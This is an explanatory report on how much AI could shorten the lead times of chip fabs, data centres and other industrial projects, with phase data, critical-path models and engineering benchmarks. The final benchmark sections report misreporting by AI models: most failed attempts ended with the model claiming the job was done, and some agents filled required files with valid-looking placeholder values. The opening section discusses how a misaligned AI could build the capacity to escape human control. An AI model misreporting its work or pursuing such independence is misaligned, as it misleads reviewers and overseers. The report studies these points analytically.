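# How far AI can shorten the design, permitting, building and commissioning of industrial projects

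## The phases of an industrial project and why their length matters

The lead time of an industrial project is the time from the decision to build a plant until the plant runs at its intended rate. For a chip factory, a power station or a large data centre, it is usually years. Engineers, regulators, equipment makers, construction crews and operators each account for part of it. How much AI can shorten those parts matters to companies because a factory earns nothing until it produces. It also matters for AI safety, because a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might need its own factories, power plants or chips before it could do without people. The years these take to build might give people time to act, unless the AI could shorten them.

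The argument that people would have time to intervene starts from AI's dependence on chips that wear out and on electricity from a grid that people operate and repair. An essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of AI, estimates that a graphics processor, the usual AI chip, lasts about five to seven years. Making a replacement takes a global supply chain, and much of the know-how is held by individual engineers. An AI that got rid of people before it could run all of this would doom itself. To be sure that it could, it would have to practise with chip factories and power stations, which are big, slow to build and hard to hide. People would find it easier to notice an AI making semiconductors than to tell whether it was deceiving them about its goals. The intervention window is the time between the first sign people could detect and the point at which they could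 no longer stop the buildup, and slow construction lengthens it.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, calls the end state a self-sufficient AI population: AI systems with enough chips, power and robots to go on copying themselves if every human died. She thinks it more likely than not within ten years of January 2026. She also points out a gap in the argument: an AI might take over and stay in control while people still did key physical jobs for it, under persuasion or threat. AI Impacts replies that the AI would have to win over everyone with the relevant skills worldwide, which looks harder than winning over a small group it chose. Another gap is that construction time offers no protection if an AI captures working fabs and power stations, though it would still need people or machines to run them.

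### What each phase takes in and hands on

Companies draw the boundaries in different places, but the work falls into six phases.

| Phase | What goes in | What comes out | Who must finish before the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A product, a target output, usually a site | Drawings, specifications, an equipment list | Engineers, who must fix the layout and main machines before regulators can judge the plant or suppliers can quote for it |
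| Permitting | Applications that describe the plant and its effects | Legal permission to build and operate | The authorities, before crews start the work that needs their consent |
| Procurement | Specifications and money | Machines and materials on site | Manufacturers and shippers, before crews can install anything |
| Building | Land, permits, drawings, materials, labour | A finished structure with its equipment in place | Construction crews and installers, before engineers can start a system up |
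| Commissioning | Installed systems, power, water, trained staff | A plant that can run as designed | Engineers, who check each system alone and then all of them together |
| Ramp | A plant that can make its first product | The intended output and quality | Operators, whose success ends the lead time |

Adding up the lengths of the six phases overstates how long a project takes, because companies start some phases before earlier ones finish. They usually do this for long-lead equipment, which includes machines such as turbines, transformers or lithography tools that a buyer must order many months ahead. Buyers order these machines based on front-end engineering, the early design work that fixes a plant's scope, layout and main equipment, while engineers are still designing the rest. Austin Commercial (2026), a builder of US fabs, tells clients that supply chain strategy begins on day one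 and that fabs stay on schedule when work on long-lead items starts early.

Early phases also need information from later ones. In *Closing The Loop* (Wachsnicht, 2022), a senior executive of the builder JE Dunn describes planning a fab from its last step to its first, because the choice of production machines determines the pipes, and the pipes determine much of the building. By his account, the people who install the machines tend to join too late, and the project goes off course once their requirements become known. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, published similar advice from Joycelyn Yue of the construction company Skanska, who says construction schedules have to match equipment deliveries.

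When phases overlap, a buyer may order a machine before the drawings are complete. If the drawings then change, the result is rework, the repetition of work because of an error or a late change. An early order also does not guarantee an early delivery. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* found too many recent projects where key mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems arrived late, even though the buyers had ordered well in advance and the suppliers had confirmed.

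### One chip factory, from decision to full output

Wachsnicht describes the order of work in a fab. The recent US case with the best documented dates is the Arizona site of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. TSMC announced its US plans in 2020 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*).

Crews begin with the base build, which is the shell of the fab and the supporting infrastructure. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on close to 300 fabs, said in a talk reported by the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest that a large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of labour and 785,000 cubic yards of concrete. The base build ends at "blow down", when the air inside is at higher pressure than the air outside, so that leaks carry dust out rather than in.

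Crews then connect the utilities, running pipes and other lines from the building's main systems to the spot where each tool (production machine) will stand. Engineers size and route these lines based on the tool layout, so they cannot finish the design until the owner has settled which tools go where. Much of the piping arrives on racks assembled off site. The fab counts as ready for equipment once the cleanroom meets its cleanliness specification and the connection points have passed inspection.

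Tool installation is the most delicate part. Blaschitz's example has 2,000 tools with about 50 connections each, or around 100,000 in total. Crews prepare the supply lines under the raised floor, set the tools in their final positions and hook them up. Three safety sign-offs follow. At the first, the tool normally gets electricity and some gases, enough for the owner's and the vendor's engineers to set it up. At the second, it gets chemicals and certain other gases. Crews connect the highly flammable and toxic supplies only at the third. A larger workforce can work on more tools at once, but each tool still has to go through the sign-offs in order.

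Qualification comes next. Engineers run test wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made, through the tools and then through the full process until the measurements match the specification. In the six-phase scheme, qualification is part of commissioning, and the tool sign-offs span building and commissioning.

A plant can take a long time to reach volume production after construction ends. TSMC told investors in April 2026 that construction of its second Arizona fab was complete and that volume production would begin in the second half of 2027 (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Chen reported in July that equipment would start moving in during the last quarter of 2026. The production target had not changed by December, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). If the schedule holds, volume production will begin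 at least fourteen months after the building was finished.

The last phase is the ramp, the period from first product to the intended output and quality. In a chip fab, operators add volume and raise the yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC's first Arizona fab began commercial production in the fourth quarter of 2024, and more than a year and a half later Chen still described it as ramping. By then, about six years had passed since TSMC announced the project, and the lead time had not ended.

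TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the April call that a fab takes, as a rule, two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, with "no shortcuts". He was answering a question about a would-be rival, Elon Musk's Terafab project, so he had some reason to stress the difficulty, but the Arizona ramp fits his estimate for that stage.

The company's newest plans are no quicker. TSMC is considering a site in Brazos County, Texas, where production would start in 2031 (Downing, 2026, *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*). The filing lists $14 billion of tools and equipment, with most of the spending in 2030. That is near the end of the construction phase, which would run from 2027 to 2031 (WinFuture, 2026, *TSMC-Planungen*). This schedule may reflect when TSMC wants the capacity as much as how fast anyone could build it.

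### How long the phases last

The most commonly quoted industry figure for a US fab is Exyte's 38 months, roughly twice its figure for Taiwan. It covers the time from the start of permitting and design until wafer production can start, so it excludes the ramp. Adding Wei's one to two years for the ramp gives a total of 50 to 62 months, or about four to five years. This total is rough because it combines two companies' figures and Wei did not define where his ramp begins.

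Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* breaks the 38 months down into 14 to 20 months for permits and design and 24 months for construction, which starts in month 14. The range may mean that design continues for up to six months after construction starts, an overlap of the kind described above, or that slower projects need 20 months before they can begin and so finish in month 44. Exyte's figures for the other regions also show construction starting at the low end of the range, so they do not settle which reading is correct.

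Data centres are simpler buildings, but their figures need more care because sources count from different events. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor gives 18 to 24 months to build the shell in most US markets. It also cites the property firm JLL's 2026 outlook, in which the average US wait for electricity is four years. That wait runs from the developer's first request for a grid connection to the date the utility can deliver the power, and it includes the utility's studies, equipment purchases, lines and substations, as well as the approvals. In 2022 the wait was 12 to 18 months.

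Yet the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to *AI data centers*, a database that the research group Epoch AI compiles from satellite images and permits. Epoch AI starts counting when land clearing or construction becomes visible. By then a developer may have been waiting years for a grid connection, so both figures can be right. The end date is partly an assumption, because Epoch AI treats a building as operational 150 days after its roof is complete, unless cooling or power equipment is still missing. The fastest projected case is Colossus 2, a Memphis data centre of Musk's company xAI, with a target of 12 months to reach one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear power plant, as Quartz (2026) reported from Epoch AI's research.

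| Plant | What the figure counts | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fab | Permitting and design, up to the start of construction | 14 months, perhaps up to 20 | Tom's Hardware, from Exyte |
| US fab | Start of construction until wafer production can start | 24 months | Tom's Hardware, from Exyte |
| Fab | Ramp | 1 to 2 years | TSMC |
| US data centre | The shell alone | 18 to 24 months | Electrical Contractor |
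| US data centre | Grid request to available power | 4 years on average | Electrical Contractor, from JLL |
| Largest AI data centres | Empty land to first operation | Under 2 years | Epoch AI |

A data centre can also open in stages more easily than a fab can. Epoch AI forecast that the first phase of Fairwater, a Microsoft site, would be running in March 2026 and the whole campus by September 2027. On that schedule, the first phase would run for eighteen months while crews finished the rest, and a figure for time to "first operation" would not include that later construction.

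### Three ways AI could help

"AI speeds up construction" can mean software that assists people, AI that directs human workers, or AI that runs robots. Nearly all the evidence so far is about the first.

With assistive software, people still make the decisions and do the physical work. McKinsey describes generative scheduling, in which planners model the physical and spatial limits on a site and use the model to test changes such as more labour or a different start-up sequence. McKinsey also reports that a "control tower", a shared digital platform for tracking progress and risks, helped cut eight weeks from one fab project. If that project would otherwise have lasted 38 months, the speedup (old duration divided by new) was about 1.05. McKinsey does not name the fab or explain how it estimated the saving, and a control tower need not contain any AI. Blaschitz puts more hope in virtual commissioning,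 where engineers test a plant's systems on a simulated copy before the real plant is ready, but Semiconductor Digest gives no figure for the time it saves.

AI could also direct workers, supplying the knowledge while people do the physical work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, the AI journalist Timothy B. Lee describes an extreme version in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly what an AI tells them. He thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. On a building site, good instructions might let a novice do an experienced electrician's job. That could help ease the shortage of skilled labour, which Yue calls the biggest constraint on the chip industry's boom, but it would not make a crew any larger. The AI would also still depend on people who could see what they were building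 and refuse to go on. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough alongside millions of robots, while Lee thinks the number is far higher, perhaps tens of millions.

AI-controlled robots would also lift the limit on manual labor. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. In his model, physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he includes construction lags. The model assumes an AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost. Lead times remain, and Binder expects the first doubling of overall production, starting from today's factories, to take several years.

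Lee expects the robots themselves to cause delays. Six years before the debate, he saw sidewalk delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere, but they still have not. He estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a humanoid prototype with all of a person's abilities to 100 million or more machines that are cheap and easy to repair. Cotra doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist. Her reasons are that AI companies are already automating as much of their own research as they can, and that they could enter the slower parts of the supply chain by buying companies or building their own.

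## Why a faster phase may not mean a faster project

How much time a faster phase saves depends on how long the phase was to begin with and on what else was going on while it ran. The simplest case is a project whose phases follow one another without overlapping. If phase i takes a time tᵢ and AI gives it a speedup of sᵢ, the whole project takes

T = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + … = Σ tᵢ/sᵢ

A phase that AI does not touch has a speedup of 1 and keeps its full length. Now suppose that AI makes some phases s times faster, that these phases took a share p of the original time, and that the rest stay the same. The speedup of the whole project is

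1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes phases that take up a fraction p of a project's time s times faster, the whole project can become at most 1/(1 − p) times faster, however large s is, because the other phases still take as long as before. This limit is called Amdahl's law, after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers in 1967. Even if AI cut half of a project's time to nothing, the project would only be twice as fast. To make a project ten times faster, AI would have to speed up phases that take at least 90% of its original time.

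Suppose a plant takes 6 months to design, 6 to permit, 24 to build, and 12 to commission and ramp up, for a total of 48 months. These numbers are invented, but they are not far from Exyte's and TSMC's figures for US fabs. Design and permitting take a quarter of the time, so even if AI reduced them to nothing, the project would still take 36 months and be only 1.33 times faster. Making both phases ten times faster would shorten the project to 37.2 months (0.6 + 0.6 + 24 + 12). Making them a hundred times faster would shorten it to 36.1 months, only about one month less. Because building takes so much longer, making it just 1.8 times faster would save about as much time as making design and permitting ten times faster.

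### Work that runs in parallel

Real projects do not run in single file. Suppose the owner of the invented plant orders its main equipment when design ends, and the machines take 30 months to arrive, much of it spent in the makers' order queues. Crews can put up the building in the meantime, but commissioning cannot start until both the building and the machines are there. (To keep the sums simple, installing the machines counts as part of commissioning here.)

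Without any speedup, building ends in month 36. The machines, ordered in month 6, also arrive in month 36, so the project still takes 48 months. If design and permitting become ten times faster, the building is ready in month 25.2, but the machines do not arrive until month 30.6. Another 12 months of commissioning and ramp bring the total to 42.6 months. This saves 5.4 months, half the 10.8 months calculated from the simple chain.

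| What becomes ten times faster | Months, as a simple chain | Months, with the equipment order |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 | 48 |
| Design and permitting | 37.2 | 42.6 |
| Design alone | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| Permitting alone | 42.6 | 48 |
| Building alone | 26.4 | 48 |
| Commissioning and ramp alone | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Everything except the equipment | 4.8 | 31.8 |

Faster permitting doesn't shorten the project, because crews finish the building early and then wait for the machines. For the same reason, even a tenfold speedup in construction, the longest phase on site, doesn't shorten it. Faster design shortens the project by the full 5.4 months it saves, because both the permits and the equipment order have to wait for the design. Any time saved in commissioning and ramp-up also comes fully off the project, because no other work runs alongside them.

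The critical path method is the general way to find out which tasks determine a project's finish date. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, described how they developed it for engineering projects at the chemical company DuPont. A planner lists every job and notes which jobs must come immediately before it, which come immediately after, and which can go on at the same time. Deliveries count as jobs, so the equipment order is listed too. A computer then works forward from the start of the project to find the earliest each job can begin, which is when the last of the jobs before it ends. Next, it works backward from the finish date to find the latest each job can end without delaying the project.

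A job's float is the time available for it minus the time it needs. A job with no float is critical, and the critical path is an unbroken chain of critical jobs from the project's start to its finish. *Ten Best Practices*, the US Government Accountability Office's guidance on schedules, explains that this is also the longest chain in the project, so it determines the earliest possible completion date. When a project has parallel work, its shortest possible duration is therefore the largest value of Σ tᵢ/sᵢ among all its paths.

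The invented plant has two critical paths of 48 months each, one through permitting and building and the other through the equipment order. A month's delay in permitting would therefore delay the plant by a month. Shortening permitting by a month would not finish the plant any sooner, because the equipment path would still take 48 months.

The critical path also moves. Once design and permitting are ten times faster, building has 5.4 months of float, and further savings on site won't shorten the project unless the machines arrive sooner. Adding up AI's savings phase by phase will therefore tend to overstate the total. The owner could order the machines earlier. If the order went out halfway through design, in month 3, they would arrive in month 33. The plant would still take 48 months, because building would now be the longer path, but faster permitting could save up to 3 months. Ordering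 early risks rework if the design then changes.

### How owners hurry projects without AI

Owners paid to speed up projects long before AI. They can add people, equipment or working hours, which schedulers call crashing, or overlap phases, which schedulers call fast-tracking.

To model crashing, Kelley and Walker gave each job two durations. The normal duration is the one at which the job costs least. The crash duration is the shortest that the technology and the site allow, however much is spent. Between the two, the cost rises as the duration falls, and in their model each further day saved costs at least as much as the one before. Their examples of constraints include a job that could employ ten men where only five have room to work, and two jobs that can't be done at the same time because one would endanger the people doing the other. Overtime has diminishing returns because tired people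 work more slowly and make more mistakes. New recruits need training from the experienced workers the project can least spare.

Parallel paths make crashing even more expensive. To finish the hypothetical plant a month earlier, the owner would have to pay to speed up both the construction and the equipment maker's work.

*Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) gives the example of the steel frame of a ten-storey building. Crews install each beam, inspectors check it, and if they find a fault, the supervisors and trades agree on a remedy before anyone corrects it. Each step takes some minimum time even with plenty of workers and cranes. The steel for the upper floors also has to wait until the beams below are in place, even if AI helps a manager find the best order for the beams.

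Fast-tracking avoids the crowding but leads to rework, which spreads through what modellers call the rework cycle. People finish a task, have it checked, and release it to the next phase if it passes. The check misses some errors, so the next phase builds on faulty work. When people find an error, they have to agree on a solution with those who caused it, who then redo the task and have it checked again. Everything that others built on the faulty work may also need changing. In a chip project, finding a short circuit in a prototype can require a new design, layout, masks and prototype, and another round of tests.

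Ford and Sterman studied a chip development project code-named Python, whose team was well trained in overlapping its phases. The project was planned to take 39 weeks. In week 39 the work was 73% complete, and progress then fell from 1.8% to 0.9% a week. The project finished in week 69, 77% late. When planning it, management had assumed that no work would have to go back to an earlier phase.

They then simulated the project with different amounts of overlap. Increasing the overlap by 50%, so that a phase could do 75% of its work at the point where it could previously do half, shortened the project by 22%. A further 50% increase shortened it by only another 6%, and increases beyond that made almost no difference.

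Contrary to the usual warning about fast-tracking, 50% more overlap in the simulation reduced the total work, including rework, from 1.55 to 1.27 times the size of the original job. But the errors left in the finished product rose from 5% to 6.7% of the project's scope, partly because busy people with outdated information catch fewer mistakes. The simulation represents a chip design, not a building, so the percentages will not transfer. However, the errors Ford and Sterman have in mind include design features that lower the yield. If an owner saved design time but left such errors in a chip or a fab, they would set back the production ramp.

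### The measured case of software

People have used generative AI most in software, so software offers the best evidence of how much of a speedup in one stage reaches the finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people in the comparison group could have been using AI without the researchers knowing.

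The main measure of coding activity is the number of commits, the sets of changes that a developer records in a project. Autocomplete tools, which suggest code as the developer types, raised commits by about 40%. Agents that write code alongside the developer brought the total rise to about 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, but releases, the packaged versions that developers publish, rose by only 30%.

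Comparing 180% with 30% slightly overstates the loss. The 180% includes agents that work on their own, which could not publish releases, and Demirer and colleagues have no estimate of these agents' effect on releases. Without them, the comparison is 140% against 30%, which is still a large loss. The gains also shrank with autocomplete alone, from 228% more lines of code to 36% more commits and 10% more releases.

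Developers may adopt new tools when they are about to be busy anyway, which could explain some of the rise in commits after they adopt AI. Demirer and colleagues checked this with two products that contain no AI. Developers who took up a paid GitHub subscription showed no lasting rise in commits. Those who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, showed a lasting rise of about 23%, far below the 109% for AI agents that work alongside the developer.

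They think this happens because people still have to review, combine and release what AI writes. They quantify this dependence with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in a fixed ratio, like bicycle frames and wheels, while at high values more of one makes up for less of the other. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of earlier stages and the human effort in later ones, so extra code is of little use without extra people to deal with it. The estimate comes from a very simplified model fitted only to the autocomplete results, and the model's predictions for the newer agents were too low for several of the middle stages. They take this as a sign that the agents also help directly with later stages, and they expect the gap between coding and releases to narrow as AI takes on more of the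 stages.

How much of this carries over to construction? The mechanism does, I think most engineers would say, but the numbers do not.

Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not hold in other fields. They count output per week, and a developer who publishes 30% more releases may not have finished any one of them sooner. Reviewing code, a later stage of software development, is work at a screen that AI can learn to do. The later stages of a fab consist of pouring concrete, connecting pipes and running test wafers, which robots might take over but software that assists people cannot. However, the owner of a half-finished fab is paying for a building that earns nothing, and so has more reason than most programmers to use time saved early on to finish sooner. On balance, a smaller share of an early gain probably carries through to the finish in construction than in software, but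 nobody has measured construction in a comparable way.

### When better design saves time later

All these calculations assume that a faster design phase produces the same design. If AI also made the design better, it could prevent rework and delay in later phases, and so save more time than the whole design phase takes. Speeding up design can take at most 6 months off the invented plant's schedule, but a design that crews could build without mistakes might save more.

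*Inter-phase Feedbacks in Construction Projects*, by Parvan, Rahmandad and Haghani, provides the most direct measurement. They fitted a model of the rework cycle to 15 building projects at a US public university and tested it on another 15. In the fitted model, mistakes were more common in design than in construction and took longer to discover. Undiscovered design errors led construction crews to make more mistakes and work more slowly. By switching these effects on and off in simulations, they estimated that the links between design and construction lengthen construction by 9.2% on average and the whole project by 5.8%, mostly because crews work more slowly.

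A perfect design would therefore cut the invented plant's 24 months of building to about 22. If the phases simply ran one after another, the project would finish about two months sooner. With the equipment order included, the saving only gives the building work more float, unless the machines also arrive sooner.

The university's projects finished construction 40 to 50% later than planned, on average. If the model's percentages apply to them, undiscovered design errors explain between a sixth and three-tenths of that overrun, depending on whether one uses the 5.8% or the 9.2%. This rough calculation leaves out other design problems, such as clients who change their minds. Parvan and colleagues also cite an older study in which design defects caused 79% of the cost of changes, and another in which design errors led to 38 to 50% of change orders. These figures are shares of changes and their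 costs, so they do not show how much sooner a project would have finished without the errors.

Estimates of the cost of design errors and rework vary widely, even among studies that share an author, the construction researcher Peter Love. In *Design Error Costs in Construction Projects*, a survey of 139 projects, respondents estimated the direct cost of design errors at 6.85% of the contract value and the indirect cost at another 7.36%. *Capturing rework costs in projects* (Love and Sohal, 2003) examined two Australian projects and found rework costs of 3.15% and 2.4%, mainly from changes by clients and users and from errors in the contract documents. *How much does field rework in construction actually cost* (2026), from the American Society of Civil Engineers, describes Love's most recent work, which used a contractor's actual cost data. Rework on site before completion averaged 0.38% of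 the contract value, or about 0.76% including corrections after completion, compared with earlier estimates of up to 12.4%.

The definitions differ, so the low figure does not refute the high ones. A contractor's rework bill may leave out much of what a design error costs the owner. Still, this contractor's spending on rework was 7.34% in its worst project, including later corrections. A vendor who promises to save 10% of a project's cost by preventing rework on site is promising to save more than that.

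Cost is also a poor guide to time. In the simulations by Parvan and colleagues, the same effects that made projects 5.8% longer made them only 0.8% more expensive. A pipe in the wrong place may be cheap to move and still hold up everyone waiting to connect a machine to it. Small rework bills therefore don't rule out AI saving a worthwhile amount of time, but it probably wouldn't save enough to cut a four-year project to two years.

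AI might save more time by finding errors sooner. Overlapping phases is risky largely because people build on mistakes before anyone notices them. If software caught the mistakes within hours, owners could overlap phases further without losing quality. Ford and Sterman's results make this plausible, but they did not test it.

AI can also slow construction if it produces designs faster than people can check them. In the model of Parvan and colleagues, crews work at about 89% of their normal speed when a tenth of the design work contains undiscovered errors. Suppose that designing the invented plant ten times faster left that many errors, that the slower process would have left none, and that nobody found the errors until construction was finished. Construction would then take about 27 months instead of 24. The plant would be ready after 45.7 months, so the faster design would save 2.3 months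 instead of 5.4.

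## Design and engineering

Engineers design a plant in steps, settling more of the design at each one. At the concept stage, a small team picks the process and capacity, sketches a layout and roughly estimates the cost. Front-end engineering then gives the owner enough detail to decide whether to commit the money. Some owners buy this step under a separate contract. Fluor (2025), a US engineering company, announced one for a proposed aviation fuel plant in North Yorkshire, a project of British Airways and the fuel company LanzaJet.

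Detailed engineering usually takes the most people. Piping, structural, electrical and control engineers work out every pipe, beam, cable and instrument, using weights and dimensions from the equipment makers. They review and correct one another's work, then release drawings marked "issued for construction", which crews can build from.

Exyte's figure of 14 to 20 months for US fabs combines design and permitting. Public figures on how engineers divide their hours between calculating, drafting, checking and waiting for suppliers are even scarcer. Hours would be a poor guide to the schedule anyway, because waiting can lengthen a project without appearing on a timesheet. An engineer who waits three weeks for a pump's dimensions, for example, works on something else in the meantime.

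In *Autonomous AI review to accelerate first production*, Waters reports the view of Wassim Ghadban, who runs AI and digital engineering at Kent, a contractor for energy projects. Ghadban thinks engineers already produce drawings and models quickly, and that projects lose time afterwards, when the documents pass between disciplines, companies and countries for review. He attributes most of the delay to coordinating people and reconciling their comments, and says problems found late force teams to revisit earlier decisions. Ghadban is arguing for AI review, so he has a reason to favour this explanation, but it is consistent with the rework cycle. If he is right, AI that only speeds up drafting will mostly lengthen the queue for review.

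### What the software does

At the concept stage, AI can propose a process and test it. *Context is all you need* (2026) describes a pair of AI agents that design ways to separate a mixture of chemicals. One agent works out the sequence of separation steps, writing its own code for the thermodynamic calculations. It passes a description of each unit to the other agent, which writes the input files for a process simulator, runs the simulation and reads the results. *Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations* (2026) describes a similar system that drafts a baseline process from a single prompt. Engineers then refine the draft and have to check it, because language models make unpredictable errors.

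Other programs generate shapes and layouts. *2026 R1* (Tolchinsky, 2026) introduces one from the engineering software company Ansys that learns from existing geometries and proposes new ones. Engineers then have to test the proposals, and a full simulation of airflow, heat or stress can take hours or days for each. To save time, they can use a fast approximation, usually called a surrogate model. They run the full simulation on a limited set of designs, train a neural network to predict the results from the shape, and use the network to screen thousands of other designs in seconds each. They still run the full simulation on the few best designs, because the network is unreliable for shapes unlike those it was trained on.

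The central drawing of a chemical plant or refinery is the piping and instrumentation diagram (P&ID), which shows every vessel, pump, valve and sensor and how they connect. According to *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams* (2026), engineers typically check P&IDs by tracing the lines by hand, which is slow and error-prone, and most industrial P&IDs are still PDFs or on paper. AI must therefore first convert the drawing into a graph, which is a list of labelled items and the connections between them. A program can then test the graph against rules, such as one requiring a shut-off valve on each side of a pump. Conversion is the less reliable step. In early trials cited by *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs* (2026), language models working directly from the drawings without constraints gave inconsistent or physically impossible readings.

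In detailed engineering, the disciplines combine their work in a 3D model. Ordinary software can already find a duct that runs through a beam. AI might catch mismatches that geometry doesn't reveal, such as a machine labelled differently in the piping and electrical files, or a datasheet that doesn't match the model. Octave's *The business value of AI in detail design* describes such mismatches as the hidden cost of detailed design, though Octave sells software that looks for them.

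Software routes pipes and cables by searching for a short path between two connections that keeps the required clearances, avoids tight bends and leaves room for maintenance. Each pipe takes space from those routed after it, so the order matters, and a computer can try far more orders than a designer can.

### What engineering companies have measured and announced

The clearest time saving comes from Bechtel, a large US engineering and construction company. Its AI agent divides a design model into work packages, the sets of tasks that crews carry out on site. David Wilson of Bechtel told the American Society of Civil Engineers that this takes minutes or hours instead of days or weeks. A person leads the process, and the planning team adjusts the result. Another Bechtel agent helps managers see the effects of a design change, given the materials already bought and the work already done. The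 time saving is the company's own figure for a single task and doesn't show how much sooner any project finished.

Contractors who receive the drawings also report saving time. In *‘Trust but verify’* (Thibault, 2026), Colin Stoner, chief information officer of Novo Construction, says an AI tool saves time in comparing one drawing package with the next, which is tedious to do by hand. As the title suggests, people still check the tool's results.

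Much of the rest is still planned or in development. Ghadban presents Kent's autonomous review as a concept, in which AI examines documents across disciplines and people validate its findings. In July 2026, Octave (2026) launched a programme in which its staff and a customer's spend 11 weeks developing an AI tool from the customer's data. Bechtel and Fluor were among the first participants. In September, Octave (2026) announced that it would build AI into the design and construction software it supplies to MAIRE, an Italian engineering group it has worked with for 20 years. *Octave advances AI workflows with engineering partners* (Chakraborty, 2026) reported that by late November MAIRE and Fluor were still developing their tools, which are meant to automate planning, P&ID compliance checks and reviews of 3D models.

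MAIRE has also been working with Microsoft and the design software company Autodesk. Microsoft (2026) reports that more than 200 MAIRE engineers are preparing over 100 AI agents for company-wide use, and that engineers can already query project data in plain language. A MAIRE manager says this shortens schedules, while the company's chief information officer says "the real business outcome isn't a number". The account gives no figure for the time saved, which makes it less useful for estimating lead times.

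Surveys suggest that most of the industry had barely started using AI by the end of 2025. Bluebeam, which makes software for building professionals, surveyed 1,000 people in architecture, engineering and construction, and 27% used AI in their operations. Of those, 94% planned to use it more in 2026. Of all respondents, 52% still used paper during design, and 43% relied on physical signatures and approvals. In a September 2025 survey by the law firm Pinsent Masons and three engineering and consulting companies, cited by Cadalyst in 2026, 24% were already taking steps to adapt their business model to AI. Both surveys predate the AI models of 2026, so current use is probably higher, but a company that uses AI somewhere in its operations may not use it to design plants.

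### Tests on real engineering tasks

Since 2025, researchers have moved from asking AI systems engineering questions to checking whether the systems' designs work. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) introduced a test that uses simulators to evaluate designs in nine fields, from structures to analogue circuits. *SimuVerity* (2026) adds 101 tasks in Simulink, a widely used program for modelling how machines and control systems behave. Its premise is that a Simulink model can run without errors and still fail to meet the engineering requirements.

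*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test. Experts wrote 1,301 tasks for 26 professional software programs covering mechanical design, physics simulation, machining, building models, electronics and 3D graphics. An automated checker reopens the submitted files and tests whether the geometry is valid, the dimensions are right and the design follows the rules. Most tasks give no partial credit. To limit costs, Gao and colleagues ran seven AI models on only 306 of the tasks.

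Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 44.7 points out of 100, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 38.6. No model scored any points on 129 of the 306 tasks. Scores depended heavily on how many programs a task involved.

| What the AI had to do | Score of Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|
| Build a model from reference drawings | 66.7 |
| Work in one named program | 50.3 |
| Solve a problem with any software it liked | 50.0 |
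| Improve a design within constraints | 32.8 |
| Choose a suitable program and use it | 25.0 |
| Carry a design through several named programs | 8.3 |

Across all seven models, only 6 of 168 attempts to carry a design through several programs succeeded. In one failure, a drawing lost its scale when the AI imported it into the next program. In another, a table of circuit-board dimensions had the wrong column name, so the next program could not use it. Four of these tasks also had a version that let the AI choose its own software and steps. The models failed all 28 attempts at the original version but succeeded in 13 of 28 at the free one. Gao and colleagues conclude that the transfers between programs are the main obstacle. Part of the improvement may come from less strict checking, because the free version checked only the final design, while the original also checked the intermediate files.

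Engineering companies must transfer files between programs because the piping designer, the structural engineer and the pump maker use different software, and each needs the others' files before the design is finished.

The strongest models also tended to stop too early. GPT-5.6 Sol reported the job done at the end of 87% of its failed attempts, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 74%. In one attempt, a model cut a channel from the wrong face of a part. In another, the model gave a mounting hole a role that did not match the original circuit board, yet reported that it had met every requirement. A reviewer who trusted that report would have sent a faulty design to the workshop.

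In *AEC-Bench*, Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents review design documents. They took real drawings and specifications from public building projects and planted errors, such as a label that pointed to the wrong element or a reference to a detail that did not exist. They then gave the agents 196 tasks of finding errors and information. The agents often failed because they could not find the right sheet. With tools that convert drawings into structured data, average scores rose by 32 points on technical questions about details and by 21 points on conflicts between specifications and drawings, but fell by about 4 points on checking whether notes matched what they pointed at. The sizes of these gains are uncertain because three of the four named researchers work for Nomic, which makes the tools, and each system tried each task only once. The design firm Arcadis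 has since invested in Nomic and plans to use its agents to review drawings and check them against building codes.

Only one of these tests compares how long AI and engineers take. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Buildrix*, collected eight projects that engineers had already finished, such as calibrating a model of a building's heating or predicting how many people would be in it. AI agents averaged 78 points out of 100 and the engineers 84. An agent took 9 minutes on average, while the engineers reported taking between 8 and 160 working hours.

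The averages understate the gap between the engineers and the agents. The engineers scored only 27 and 56 on two of the eight tasks because the pass marks were close to their own results. On the other six, they averaged about 98 with each task weighted equally. About a fifth of the agents' attempts failed, and some failures were hard to spot. When they could not reach a weather service or a simulator, several agents filled the required files with placeholder values that looked valid.

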